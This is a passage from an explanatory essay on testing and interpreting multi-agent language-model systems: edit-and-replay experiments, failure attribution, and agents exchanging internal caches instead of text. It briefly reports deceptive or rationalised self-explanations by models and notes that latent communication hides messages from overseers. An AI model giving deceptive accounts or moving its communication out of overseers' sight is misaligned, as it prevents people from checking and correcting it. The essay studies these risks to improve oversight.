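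Features that only one model has are another problem. Jiralerspong and Bricken found directions in Qwen with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. If B ran on Qwen and one of these directions affected its decisions, a vocabulary taken from A's features wouldn't include it.

Finally, B might detect anger as well as A does but ignore it when deciding on refunds. We have to run the system to find out.

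### Testing the chain

We can test the explanation by recording the run, replaying it with the message edited, testing the feature inside each model, and then swapping B's base model. The results below are invented.

The record should include the complaint, the summary, B's instructions, any lookup results, and the exact versions and settings of both models. Zhu and colleagues point out that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of how their agents reason and interact.

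Next, we replace "the customer is furious that the kettle arrived broken" with "the customer reports that the kettle arrived broken". Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so we run B 100 times on each version. B pays 80 times with the angry phrase and 40 times without it. The effect is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 28 to 52. We should also make edits unrelated to anger, such as changing the kettle to a toaster, in case B reacts to any change. We should repeat the test on other complaints, because this one may be unusual.

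Editing has an advantage over removing parts of the system because B still gets a complete summary after an edit, but would have none to read if we removed A. SHAP, a popular method for dividing up credit, relies on such removals because it compares results across all combinations of parts. Zhu and colleagues explain that this makes little sense for agents that depend on each other.

If we can read the models' activations, we can test the anger feature in each. In A, we weaken it while A reads the complaint and see whether "furious" disappears from the summary. In B, we keep the angry summary but weaken B's own anger feature. If refunds fall from 80% to 50%, the feature accounts for 30 of the 40 points. The other 10 might come from another feature, such as urgency, or from anger we failed to suppress. We should also weaken random directions by the same amount, because any large disturbance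 might make B refuse more often.

Finally, we run B on another base model and give it the same two versions of the summary:

| B's base model | Refunds, neutral summary | Refunds, angry summary | Effect of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Second model | 55% | 60% | 5 points |

"Tone drives refunds" explains the first system but not the second. With 100 replays per version, the 5-point effect has an interval of about −9 to 19 points, so it may be zero. We would need about 750 replays of each version to tell a 5-point effect from zero. The difference between the two models is much clearer, at 35 points with an interval of about 17 to 53. By the earlier calculation, strengthening A's anger feature raises refunds by 3.5 points in the second system instead of 28, although A is unchanged.

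This test should reuse A's recorded summaries. If A wrote new ones, we couldn't tell whether a change in refunds came from B's model or from the summaries.

The swap shows where the old explanation fails but doesn't supply a new one. To explain the second system, we would have to edit other parts of the summary, such as the price of the kettle or the evidence that it was broken.

### Why real agents are harder to test

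Some of these steps are much harder with a real agent. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a single agent that ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used live websites. At each step, the agent had to choose an action from a list it was given. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% weren't on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist.

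A probe applied to the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering along a probe direction corrected 85% of the errors but broke 7% of the valid actions. At these rates, steering would correct about 277 of every 1,000 actions and break about 47.

However, the steering lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. This would be a serious problem in a mixed-model system, because if we changed A's base model, A might format its messages differently, and a direction that used to work in B might stop working.

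Editing was difficult too. Aghzal and colleagues removed the agent's correct choice from its list of actions to see whether it would make one up. It did so in only 38% of cases, and the edited and original runs diverged so much that after a single step the researchers could no longer compare them. In another test, they corrupted the list with random noise, but in half of the valid steps the agent had used the same value before and could recover it from its history.

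The same thing could happen in the shop if B can see the original complaint as well as the summary. Deleting "furious" from the summary may then change nothing, even if anger strongly affects refunds, so we would have to edit every copy of the information. When the agents exchange several messages, comparing the final outcomes of many replays also makes more sense than matching two runs step by step.

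### How errors build up

Explanations of long chains are less reliable than explanations of single links. Suppose a system has three links, and our explanation of each one holds 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one link makes failures at the others neither more nor less likely, all three explanations hold together

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

or about 73% of the time. With ten links, the figure falls to 35%. For three links to hold together 90% of the time, each would have to hold about 96.5% of the time.

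The independence assumption matters because all three explanations would hold on 90% of inputs if they failed on the same ones, such as sarcastic complaints, but on only 70% if no two failed on the same input.

There is some evidence that agents' own mistakes aren't independent. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 debates in which groups of agents reached a wrong answer. Agents that agreed too early were 2.79 times as likely to ignore a tool's result later. Teams whose agents all ran on the same model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams, but failed more often to recover from mistakes. The researchers suggest that agents on the same model coordinate easily but share blind spots. If so, mistakes in a mixed-model system may be closer to independent. But nobody has measured whether our explanations of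 the agents also fail together.

### Which agent caused the failure?

Failure attribution tries to identify the agent and the step that made a system fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines it as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails.

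Under these definitions, different agents can be at fault for the same failure. Suppose A writes the wrong order number in its summary. B could check the number against the customer's name, but it doesn't, and it refunds the wrong order. Under one definition, A made the decisive error, because correcting its summary would have prevented the failure. Under the other, B is at fault, because the failure became inevitable only when B issued the refund. A developer using the first definition might fix A's summaries, while one using the second might add a check before B pays.

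Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from the logs of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then tested whether language models could find the decisive errors from the logs. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time.

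Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on the same dataset. They also trained linear probes on the activations of small open models reading the logs. Each probe scored every step, and they took the highest-scoring step as the answer. The table gives the percentage of failures for which each method found the right step.

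| Method | Automatically generated systems (9 steps on average) | Hand-crafted system (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 50.8 | 35.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, best of three prompting methods | 14.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, probe | 47.6 | 28.6 |
| Random guess (rough estimate) | 11 | 3 |

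Zheng and colleagues conclude that models hold more information about the failing step than their answers show. But the probes had an advantage in this comparison, because they were trained on labelled failures and the prompted models were not. A probe might learn patterns specific to the dataset, such as where in a log the failures usually occur. The percentages for the hand-crafted system also imply only 28 test cases, so each case changes the result by 3.6 percentage points.

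Reading the logs does not always reveal why a run failed. Pitre and colleagues examined 500 debates that ended with the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, so a reasoning error in a failed run is weak evidence that it caused the failure. Sticking to a wrong view of the question was much more informative, since it occurred in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones.

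Even when we know which agent failed, we don't know whether its base model, its instructions or its role caused the failure. To separate these causes, we would have to swap the base model and keep everything else the same. Who&When offers little help because every agent in its automatically generated systems ran on GPT-4o.

### What have studies of mixed-model systems found?

Studies of multi-agent failures often use the same model for every agent. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified failures in more than 1,600 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. They attributed 44.2% of the failures to system design, 32.3% to misalignment between agents and 23.5% to poor checking of the work. Each configuration used a single language model. When the researchers compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they swapped the model for the whole system, so the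 comparison can't show how much the model matters in any one role.

The base model does seem to affect how a system fails. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that different models produce distinct patterns of failure, and that language models acting as judges can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when given the same inputs. A mixed-model system may therefore need several judges as well as several explanations.

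*TriEx* deliberately mixes models and comes closest to the edit-and-replay test. Its six models were GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, Grok-3-Mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama-4-Maverick. They played 50 matches of 30 hands, along with five simple programs with fixed strategies. Before each action, the models explained what they were about to do. They also kept numerical ratings of every opponent, which they could consult when deciding.

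Wang and colleagues changed one rating, for example by raising aggressiveness from 0.5 to about 0.92, and reran the decision with the rest of the situation unchanged. They did 50 reruns for each model and direction of change. Changing the aggressiveness rating altered 26% of actions, and changing the risk tolerance rating altered 27%. Of these changes, 88% to 89% were in the expected direction. The models read the ratings as part of their input, so the test shows that the models used them, but not that the ratings matched anything in the models' activations.

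The explanations became less reliable as the game became more complex. A judge model classed 31% of them as rationalisations before any shared cards were on the table, and 61% to 65% afterwards. A checker with fixed rules found fewer rationalisations, but their share still rose from 15% to between 27% and 39%.

The models in *TriEx* influenced each other through their bets rather than messages, so the experiment doesn't test a chain like the one in the shop. Pitre and colleagues studied agents that exchanged messages, including teams whose agents ran on different models. All of their models were open, so they could have examined activations, but they analysed only the text of the debates.

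No study appears to have traced a feature in a working system from one base model, through a message, into a different base model. Aghzal and colleagues looked inside a single model working alone, and describe the mechanisms behind agents' failures in realistic settings as largely unknown.

### When a model is closed

Many commercial models are closed, so outsiders can send them text and read their replies but can't see their activations. If B is closed, we can still record its runs, edit its messages and swap it for another model, but we can't test whether an anger feature mediates the effect. Replays are also less reliable, because the provider may update the model after the original run.

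We could study an open model in B's place. The shop example shows the risk, since the two models responded very differently to the same phrase. We should at least check that the open model reacts to edited messages as B does. Even if it does, the causes might differ.

Another option is to use the probes of Zheng and colleagues, which work on logs from any system because they need access only to the model that reads the logs. They can help find the step where a closed agent went wrong, but they don't show what happened inside that agent.

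The developers of closed models can do more. If A and B come from rival companies, A's developer can measure how the anger feature changes A's summaries, and B's developer can measure how those summaries change B's decisions. They can then combine their results using the calculation above, without sharing their models' weights. They only need to agree on which messages to test.

### Is it enough to study the messages?

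Features are hard to trace, but we may not need them to explain these systems. Najarro and colleagues argue that groups of language-model agents are unusually easy to interpret because they communicate in natural language, so researchers can read the exchanges and ask the agents why they acted. This argument is strong when text is the only connection between the agents. Once we know exactly what message agent B received from agent A, nothing else about A can help explain B's decision. Researchers can also edit the message and replay it, even with closed models, to get direct evidence of what B responded to.

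Asking the agents about themselves gives weaker evidence. Najarro and colleagues acknowledge that models' self-reports can be deceptive and recommend combining them with other evidence. The rationalised explanations in *TriEx* support this advice.

Edits also test only the messages we think of trying. Suppose we have shown that "furious" raises refunds, and the next summary reads "the customer expected better after twenty years of loyalty". We can't predict from that test what B will do with this sentence. If we have also shown that B's anger feature drives its refunds, we can check whether the sentence activates that feature and predict B's decision. Testing hundreds of phrases instead would probably cover most ordinary complaints, so the feature is most useful for unusual messages, especially ones that affect B for reasons a human reader wouldn't notice.

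For now, I think message tests should come first. They are simpler, work on every model, and would have been enough to show that tone matters in one version of the shop and hardly at all in the other. Tests inside the models become worthwhile when we need to predict how the system will handle new messages. Even then, we would have to check those predictions, because the direction Aghzal and colleagues found stopped working well after a small change in format.

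## What changes if agents exchange internal states instead of text?

In the online shop, agent B could respond only to what agent A wrote. Some experimental systems remove this limit by sending numbers from inside A directly to B. Researchers call this latent communication, where "latent" means internal and does not refer to the latents of an SAE. Whether the models share features matters more here, because B has to use A's representations themselves. Latent communication also removes the messages that an overseer would otherwise read and edit.

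### Why skip the text?

One reason for agents to exchange internal states instead of text is speed, since a model writes text one token at a time. In a test in *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min et al., 2025), a small Qwen model took 1.3 seconds to write an 80-token message to another model, while converting its internal state for that model took 0.09 seconds.

The other reason is that writing discards information. Agent A may represent how angry the customer is, how confident it is in that estimate, and what the customer bought last year, but write in its summary only that the customer is unhappy.

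Designers have tried sending several kinds of internal state:

- **Hidden states** are activations from one layer, with one vector per token.
- **The attention cache**, or KV cache, covers every layer. When a transformer reads a token, each layer computes a key and a value from the activation. Later tokens use the keys to decide which earlier tokens to attend to, and the values to get information from them. The model stores both to avoid computing them again. With A's cache, B can attend to A's tokens almost as if it had read them itself.
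- **A learned code** is a compressed format. One network packs A's states into it and another unpacks them for B.

*Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, ranks hidden states as less informative than the full cache because they lack the keys. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *See What I See, Know What I Think* that their caches take up 27 to 30 megabytes per message, compared with 3 to 4 kilobytes for text.

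Two copies of the same model can use each other's caches directly. Agents on different base models need a translator, because their caches differ in number of layers, vector width and coordinate system. The translator does the same job as a stitching map, usually at many layers at once.

### Cache-to-Cache, step by step

Fu and colleagues call the sending model the Sharer and the other the Receiver. Their method works like this:

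1. Both models read the same question, and each computes its own cache.
2. To pair the tokens, the method turns each Receiver token back into text and splits that text with the Sharer's tokenizer. If this gives several tokens, it keeps the longest.
3. To pair the layers, it matches the last layer of one model with the last layer of the other, then the second-to-last layers, and so on until the shallower model runs out.
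4. At each pair of layers, a small network called a fuser combines the two caches and adds the result to the Receiver's cache. A learned gate can switch this off for a layer.
5. The Receiver writes its answer using the fused cache.

If $C_n$ is the Receiver's cache at layer $n$, and $S_{g(n)}$ is the Sharer's cache at the matching layer, the fused cache is

$$C_n + F_n\big(C_n,\, S_{g(n)}\big)$$

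Training changes only the fusers and gates, while both models stay frozen. The objective is for the Receiver to predict the next token of good answers to 500,000 general prompts.

The table gives average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks, with Qwen3-0.6B as the Receiver. Alone, it scored 37.0%.

| Sharer | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with fused cache | Speed-up over text |
|---|---|---|---|
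| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6% | 48.0% | 3.5 times |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.4% | 46.6% | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3-4B Base | 45.8% | 48.8% | 14.4 times |

The text baseline was weak, though. The prompt limited the Sharer to one sentence of background knowledge and barred it from answering the question, while the cache could convey an answer. The fusers also had training that the text channel lacked.

Fu and colleagues ran a more revealing control in which a copy of the Receiver acted as the Sharer. Accuracy rose to 46.4%, compared with 48.0% when Qwen2.5-0.5B was the Sharer. So about 9.5 of the 11 points gained didn't require a different model. The other 1.5 points may reflect what Qwen2.5 contributed, but the difference is small.

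When a translated cache replaced the Receiver's own cache instead of being added to it, accuracy fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. In this system, the Receiver could use the Sharer's states only as a supplement to its own.

### Sending a question the receiver hasn't seen

Chen, Zhang and colleagues designed a translator whose output can replace the receiver's own reading of a text. They first trained it on general text to turn the sender's cache into the cache the receiver would have computed from the same text. They then trained it on three sets of problems, showing the receiver the question only half the time.

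The table shows the percentage of correct answers when Qwen3-8B sent messages to Qwen3-4B. In the last two columns, the receiver never saw the question.

| Benchmark | Related problems in training? | 4B alone, with the question | Text message only | Cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Yes | 82.4 | 28.0 | 91.4 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | Yes | 44.2 | 69.4 | 81.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | Yes | 89.2 | 23.7 | 93.6 |
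| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | No | 65.0 | 25.2 | 77.1 |
| MedQA (medicine) | No | 47.7 | 22.9 | 64.6 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | No | 88.0 | 23.2 | 90.0 |

The receiver scored 91% on maths problems it was not shown. This is good evidence that the translated cache carries specific content, since the receiver could hardly have solved them otherwise. The results are weaker evidence that the cache works better than text. On the four multiple-choice benchmarks, the text scores are close to guessing, perhaps because the messages left out the answer options. Forwarding the question would have avoided this.

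In another experiment, two senders each read a document without knowing the question, and the receiver then had to combine information from both documents to answer it. With Qwen3-8B senders and a Qwen3-4B receiver, the receiver got the answer exactly right 56% of the time with cache messages and 24% with text. The text messages contained the full documents, so lost information can't explain the gap. The most likely reason is that only the translator had been trained on this task.

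Transfer between model families was less general. When Mistral-7B sent its cache to Qwen3-4B without the question, the cache worked better than text on the three benchmarks related to the training problems and worse on the other three.

### Does a working translator show shared features?

Training can make a translator useful in ways that have little to do with shared features. The translator might learn to send a signal such as "reason step by step", which would help on many questions regardless of what the sender had read. Several controls can help rule this out.

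The most direct test is to send the receiver a cache computed from a different question. If it helps just as much as the right one, the receiver isn't using the content. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) applied this test to three published systems in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*. They gave the sender four invented facts, each linking one made-up word to another, and asked the receiver which word went with a given one. The receiver chose from four options and could get the facts only through the cache. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

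| System | Models | Right cache | Cache from another example | Cache of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | Copies of Qwen3-8B | 100 | 11 | 2 |
| KVComm (11 of 36 layers) | Copies of Qwen3-8B | 32 | 23 | 24 |
| Cache-to-Cache | Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 23 | 23 | 6 |

With LatentMAS, the receiver scored below chance when given the wrong cache, because it often followed the wrong facts. With Cache-to-Cache, the only system here that links different models, the right cache was no better than the wrong one. A cache of zeros was much worse, so comparing only "cache" with "no cache" would have suggested that the receiver was getting information from the sender.

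Cache-to-Cache may still transfer content in some cases. Its designers built it for two models that read the same question, and the test used one released translator on made-up words. Cheng and colleagues say they aren't calling its benchmark gains an artefact.

On ordinary benchmarks, the receiver can often do without the specific content of the message. When copies of Qwen3-8B answered medical questions with LatentMAS, zeroing the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, but swapping in another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) found that LatentMAS raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 by 15 points, of which 8.3 remained when the message came from a different problem. The other 6.7 points depended on the right content, but with 60 problems, the 95% interval for that part runs from 0.4 to 12.5.

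Another control is to test on new tasks, which the Mistral results show is important. It is also useful to compare the receiver's performance with a translated cache to its performance with its own. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, translated caches among Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. On questions answered with a phrase from a text, the translated caches scored 21% higher on average than the receivers' own. A perfect translation would only match the receiver's own cache, so the translator had probably learned something else, such as the expected form of an answer.

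Their results also show that a translated cache can be similar to the receiving model's own cache and still lead to much lower accuracy. A simpler translator from Llama to Qwen produced a cache with a cosine similarity of 0.74 to Qwen's own, but accuracy was 42% with the translated cache, compared with 72% with Qwen's own.

Even if a message carries the right content to new tasks, the two models might not share features. A powerful translator could work out which words A had read and then compute what B would have stored for them. This requires only that both caches record the words. The translator of Chen, Zhang and colleagues might have enough capacity to do some of this, since it uses a separate nonlinear network for each group of keys and values in each layer.

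Restricting the translator to a rotation would make this much harder. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rotation, calculated directly instead of trained, to fit the sender's last-layer hidden states to the receiver's input, and also adjusts their length and position. Suppose such a map, fitted on general text, carried invented facts from Llama to Qwen, and Qwen's answers changed when we swapped the messages. This would be much stronger evidence of a common code than an accuracy gain from a trained fuser. No study appears to have combined all these controls for two model families.

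*Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025) takes a mathematical approach instead, modeling the agents' internal states as mixtures of hidden "thoughts". It proves that, under its assumptions, the thoughts two agents share can be separated from all the others, though their order remains unknown. Experiments are needed to test whether real language models meet those assumptions.

### Can anyone read the messages?

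Most of the SAEs described earlier can't be applied directly to these messages, because they take the residual stream as input, while a cache contains keys and values. But each layer computes its keys by multiplying the normalised residual stream by a matrix $W_K$. If "anger" has the direction $d$ in the residual stream, it should appear in the keys roughly as $W_K d$. We could look for it there, although $W_K$ may shrink some directions to nothing, and many models also rotate each key according to its position in the text.

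The natural choice for reading a translated message is a dictionary for the receiver. This makes most sense if the translator learned to reproduce the receiver's own cache, as in the first stage of training used by Chen, Zhang and colleagues. A fuser trained only on answers may produce vectors that the receiver would never compute, and a dictionary could give these plausible but wrong labels. The same applies to a natural language autoencoder. No study appears to have used one to read messages between agents.

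Wu and Zhu (2026) ran the closest direct test of a dictionary in *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*. They trained an SAE on messages between two different models that handle both images and text, Qwen3.5-9B and LFM2.5-VL-1.6B. The messages used a learned code with 1,026 positions of 512 numbers each. When the SAE rebuilt the messages from only four active latents per position, average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell only from 49.85% to 49.77%.

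This shows that the messages are easy to compress, but not that anyone can read them. Only 50 of the SAE's 4,096 latents ever fired, and nearly the same ones fired for maths, medicine and programming. Wu and Zhu warn that this could be because the SAE's training failed, or because the code keeps its meaningful content in just 18 positions. They didn't work out what the latents represent. When they removed the latents at one position, they measured the damage to the reconstruction but not the effect on the receiver's answers. They also didn't test swapped messages, so accuracy may have held up partly because the receiver didn't need the messages.

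*HyLaT* (2026) provides more indirect evidence. It lets agents exchange both text and internal vectors, and the vectors cluster by the dataset each question came from. The clusters can show that a message is about medicine, but not what one agent told another about a patient.

Some designs make part of the content easier to trace. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) compresses a cache by keeping only the entries for selected tokens, so researchers can look up which words those entries came from. The kept words included over 91% of the evidence needed to answer the questions at 16-fold compression, and 50% to 63% at 128-fold. But an entry may also hold information about the surrounding text, which the word alone doesn't reveal.

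### What the shop loses without a transcript

Suppose A now sends B its cache instead of a summary. We can no longer delete "furious" and count refunds, as we did earlier, because the cache has no such word to delete. But we can still edit the complaint. If we run A on an angry and a neutral version and pass each cache to B, the difference in refunds measures the effect of the customer's tone, again provided that B can't see the complaint itself. We can also give B the cache from another customer's complaint. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a system designed to let researchers swap the sender's message in this way without changing the receiver's context.

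We learn less from these tests about how the effect reached B. With text, we could rule out any fact that A left out of its summary, such as this being the customer's fifth refund request. A cache may carry that fact along with everything else A computed, so we would also have to test whether it affected B. We would need access to both models' internals and a direction that reliably represents the fact. We could then remove that direction from the cache and see whether refunds change.

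Agents can also send both text and a cache. Fu and colleagues tried this on GSM8K, with one agent interpreting each maths problem and another solving it. Accuracy was 61% with text, 63% with the cache and 78% with both. An overseer could read the text, but it would be only part of the message. For example, if B paid a refund after reading "the customer reports a broken kettle", the reason might be in the cache instead of the text.
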